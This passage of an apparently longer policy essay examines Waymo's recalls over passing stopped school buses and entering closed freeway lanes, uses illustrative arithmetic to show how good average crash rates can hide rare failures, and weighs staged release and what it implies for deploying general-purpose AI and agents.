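The vehicle counts come from the recall filings and, for the flood recall, from a letter by NHTSA (2026). Each count covers all the vehicles that had the fault, including any that had not malfunctioned.

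Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents that led to its latest freeway recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of November it was still working on the remedy. Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the agency has given no date for a decision. Waymo still operates on ordinary streets and still runs freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

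### How a good average can hide a rare situation

A robotaxi can be much safer than a human driver overall and much worse near school buses. If Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles, they would have met 500 over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study. The rate of one per 100,000 miles is invented, because Waymo's recall report does not give the real one.

If the cars wrongly drove past 10% of those buses, and human drivers only 1%, the cars would commit 50 violations instead of five. If one violation in 50 injured a child, total crashes would rise from 64 to 65, and the rate from 1.28 to 1.30 per million miles. Waymo's cars would still have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though they wrongly passed those buses ten times as often, a mistake that could kill a child.

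To see how bad the cars could get before the average gave them away, let w be the share of miles that include a stopped school bus, a the crash rate on all other miles and b the crash rate on miles with a bus. The overall rate is

(1 − w)a + wb.

With w = 1/100,000 and a = 1.28 per million miles, the overall rate reaches the human rate of 4.06 only when b is about 0.28. The cars would have to crash in more than a quarter of their encounters with school buses to match the human rate.

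Even the small rise from 64 to 65 would probably not appear in practice, because most violations do not end in a crash. None of the 12 citations in the school bus recall involved a collision, so that fault added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Crash statistics and violation counts do not contradict each other, because they measure different things.

A better measure would be the number of violations per bus encountered. Waymo's total mileage was 127 million at the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and 170.7 million at the end of December. At that pace, its cars drove about 24 million miles between the first and last of the 12 citations, or two million miles per citation. If they met a stopped bus every 100,000 miles, they were cited at one bus in 20, and if they met one every 10,000 miles,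 at one in 200. The recall filing does not give the rate at which the cars met stopped buses, and police do not see every violation.

Even with separate reporting, rare situations would be hard to measure. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week by March 2026, which would mean about 40 stopped buses a week at the invented rate. If a fault appeared at one bus in 1,000, the rule of three implies that it would take about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. That would take 75 weeks, during which the software would have changed many times. Tests on a closed road with a borrowed school bus could produce 3,000 encounters much sooner, although they would all be much alike.

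### Whether staged release worked

There is a good case that it did. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known school bus failure, and the company traced the cause and updated every car within two months. It offered freeway rides in only a minority of its cities and could suspend them quickly when something went wrong, without stopping the rest of its service. The known failures near school buses and in closed lanes could have killed people but apparently injured nobody. Waymo estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury crashes. Even if the true number is half that, keeping the cars on test tracks until they could handle every closure would have led to more injuries.

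The opposing view is that the companies tested their cars on people who had not agreed to take part, such as children getting off a bus and workers behind a row of cones, most of whom gained nothing from the service. School bus cameras and police officers supplied much of the evidence, at public expense. The situations were also foreseeable, since every new driver learns about school buses, and highway agencies plan many closures in advance and put up signs for them. Staged release is easier to defend as a way of finding problems that nobody could have listed, such as the car that classified itself as blocking a bus, than as a substitute for testing ordinary hazards.

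The failures after each fix are more telling than the first ones, because the argument for learning from use depends on fixes lasting. Cars continued to pass school buses after the November 2025 update, and they entered closed lanes in the autumn after Waymo changed the software in June. The fixes may still have helped, but nobody outside the company can tell, because the filings don't include how many buses or closures the cars met before and after each one.

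The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo seems not to have done so. Topka (2025), then NHTSA's director of defects investigation, asked in an email of 24 November 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo had done this or planned to, and the district was still asking for it in January. A pause of a few hours on school days would have lost Waymo some fares, but it would have protected children while the company checked that its fix worked. Waymo did narrow its operating domain on freeways, but it widened the domain again in June, about five weeks after the Bay Area incidents, and the problem returned.

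Staged release therefore limited the harm better than it corrected the faults. Developers can correct faults more reliably by testing each fix in contexts other than the one that prompted it. After the Phoenix incidents, for example, Waymo could have set aside closures from other cities, marked with cones instead of ramp signs, to test its fix, and kept its cars off freeways until they passed. Its filings do not describe the tests in enough detail to tell whether it did something like this.

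The need for such tests will grow with the fleet. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, more than four times as many as it recalled in November. If the next fault occurs as often per car and takes as long to fix, it will cause more than four times as many failures.

### What may not carry over to general-purpose AI

This record exists largely because the law requires it. California has collected crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and NHTSA has done so nationally since 2021. But companies do not have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo did so among those in the IIHS study, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the others. IIHS considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies that offer general-purpose assistants do not have to report each piece of bad advice, and outsiders are unlikely to see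 it, whereas drivers, parents and cameras can witness a car passing a school bus.

Driving also has clearer boundaries than an AI assistant's work. Waymo can take its cars off freeways because maps show where the freeways are. A developer can tell an assistant not to discuss certain subjects, but dangerous requests arrive through the same text box as harmless ones, and people can reword them. A robotaxi's passengers can choose only where to go, and the car can be compared with human drivers on the same roads. An assistant with open-ended uses has neither advantage.

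Some developers of other AI systems can stop a deployed system the way a robotaxi company can. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can update or ground every car. A company that runs a language model on its own computers has similar control, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o showed, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Agents can also be harder to stop safely than cars, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a customer's records may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished.

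The refund agent is more like a robotaxi than a general-purpose assistant. It does one job, the shop can switch it off, and its record can be compared with that of human clerks. The shop could follow much of Waymo's approach, but it would need to count disputes separately from routine refunds and test each fix on kinds of disputes the agent had not yet mishandled.
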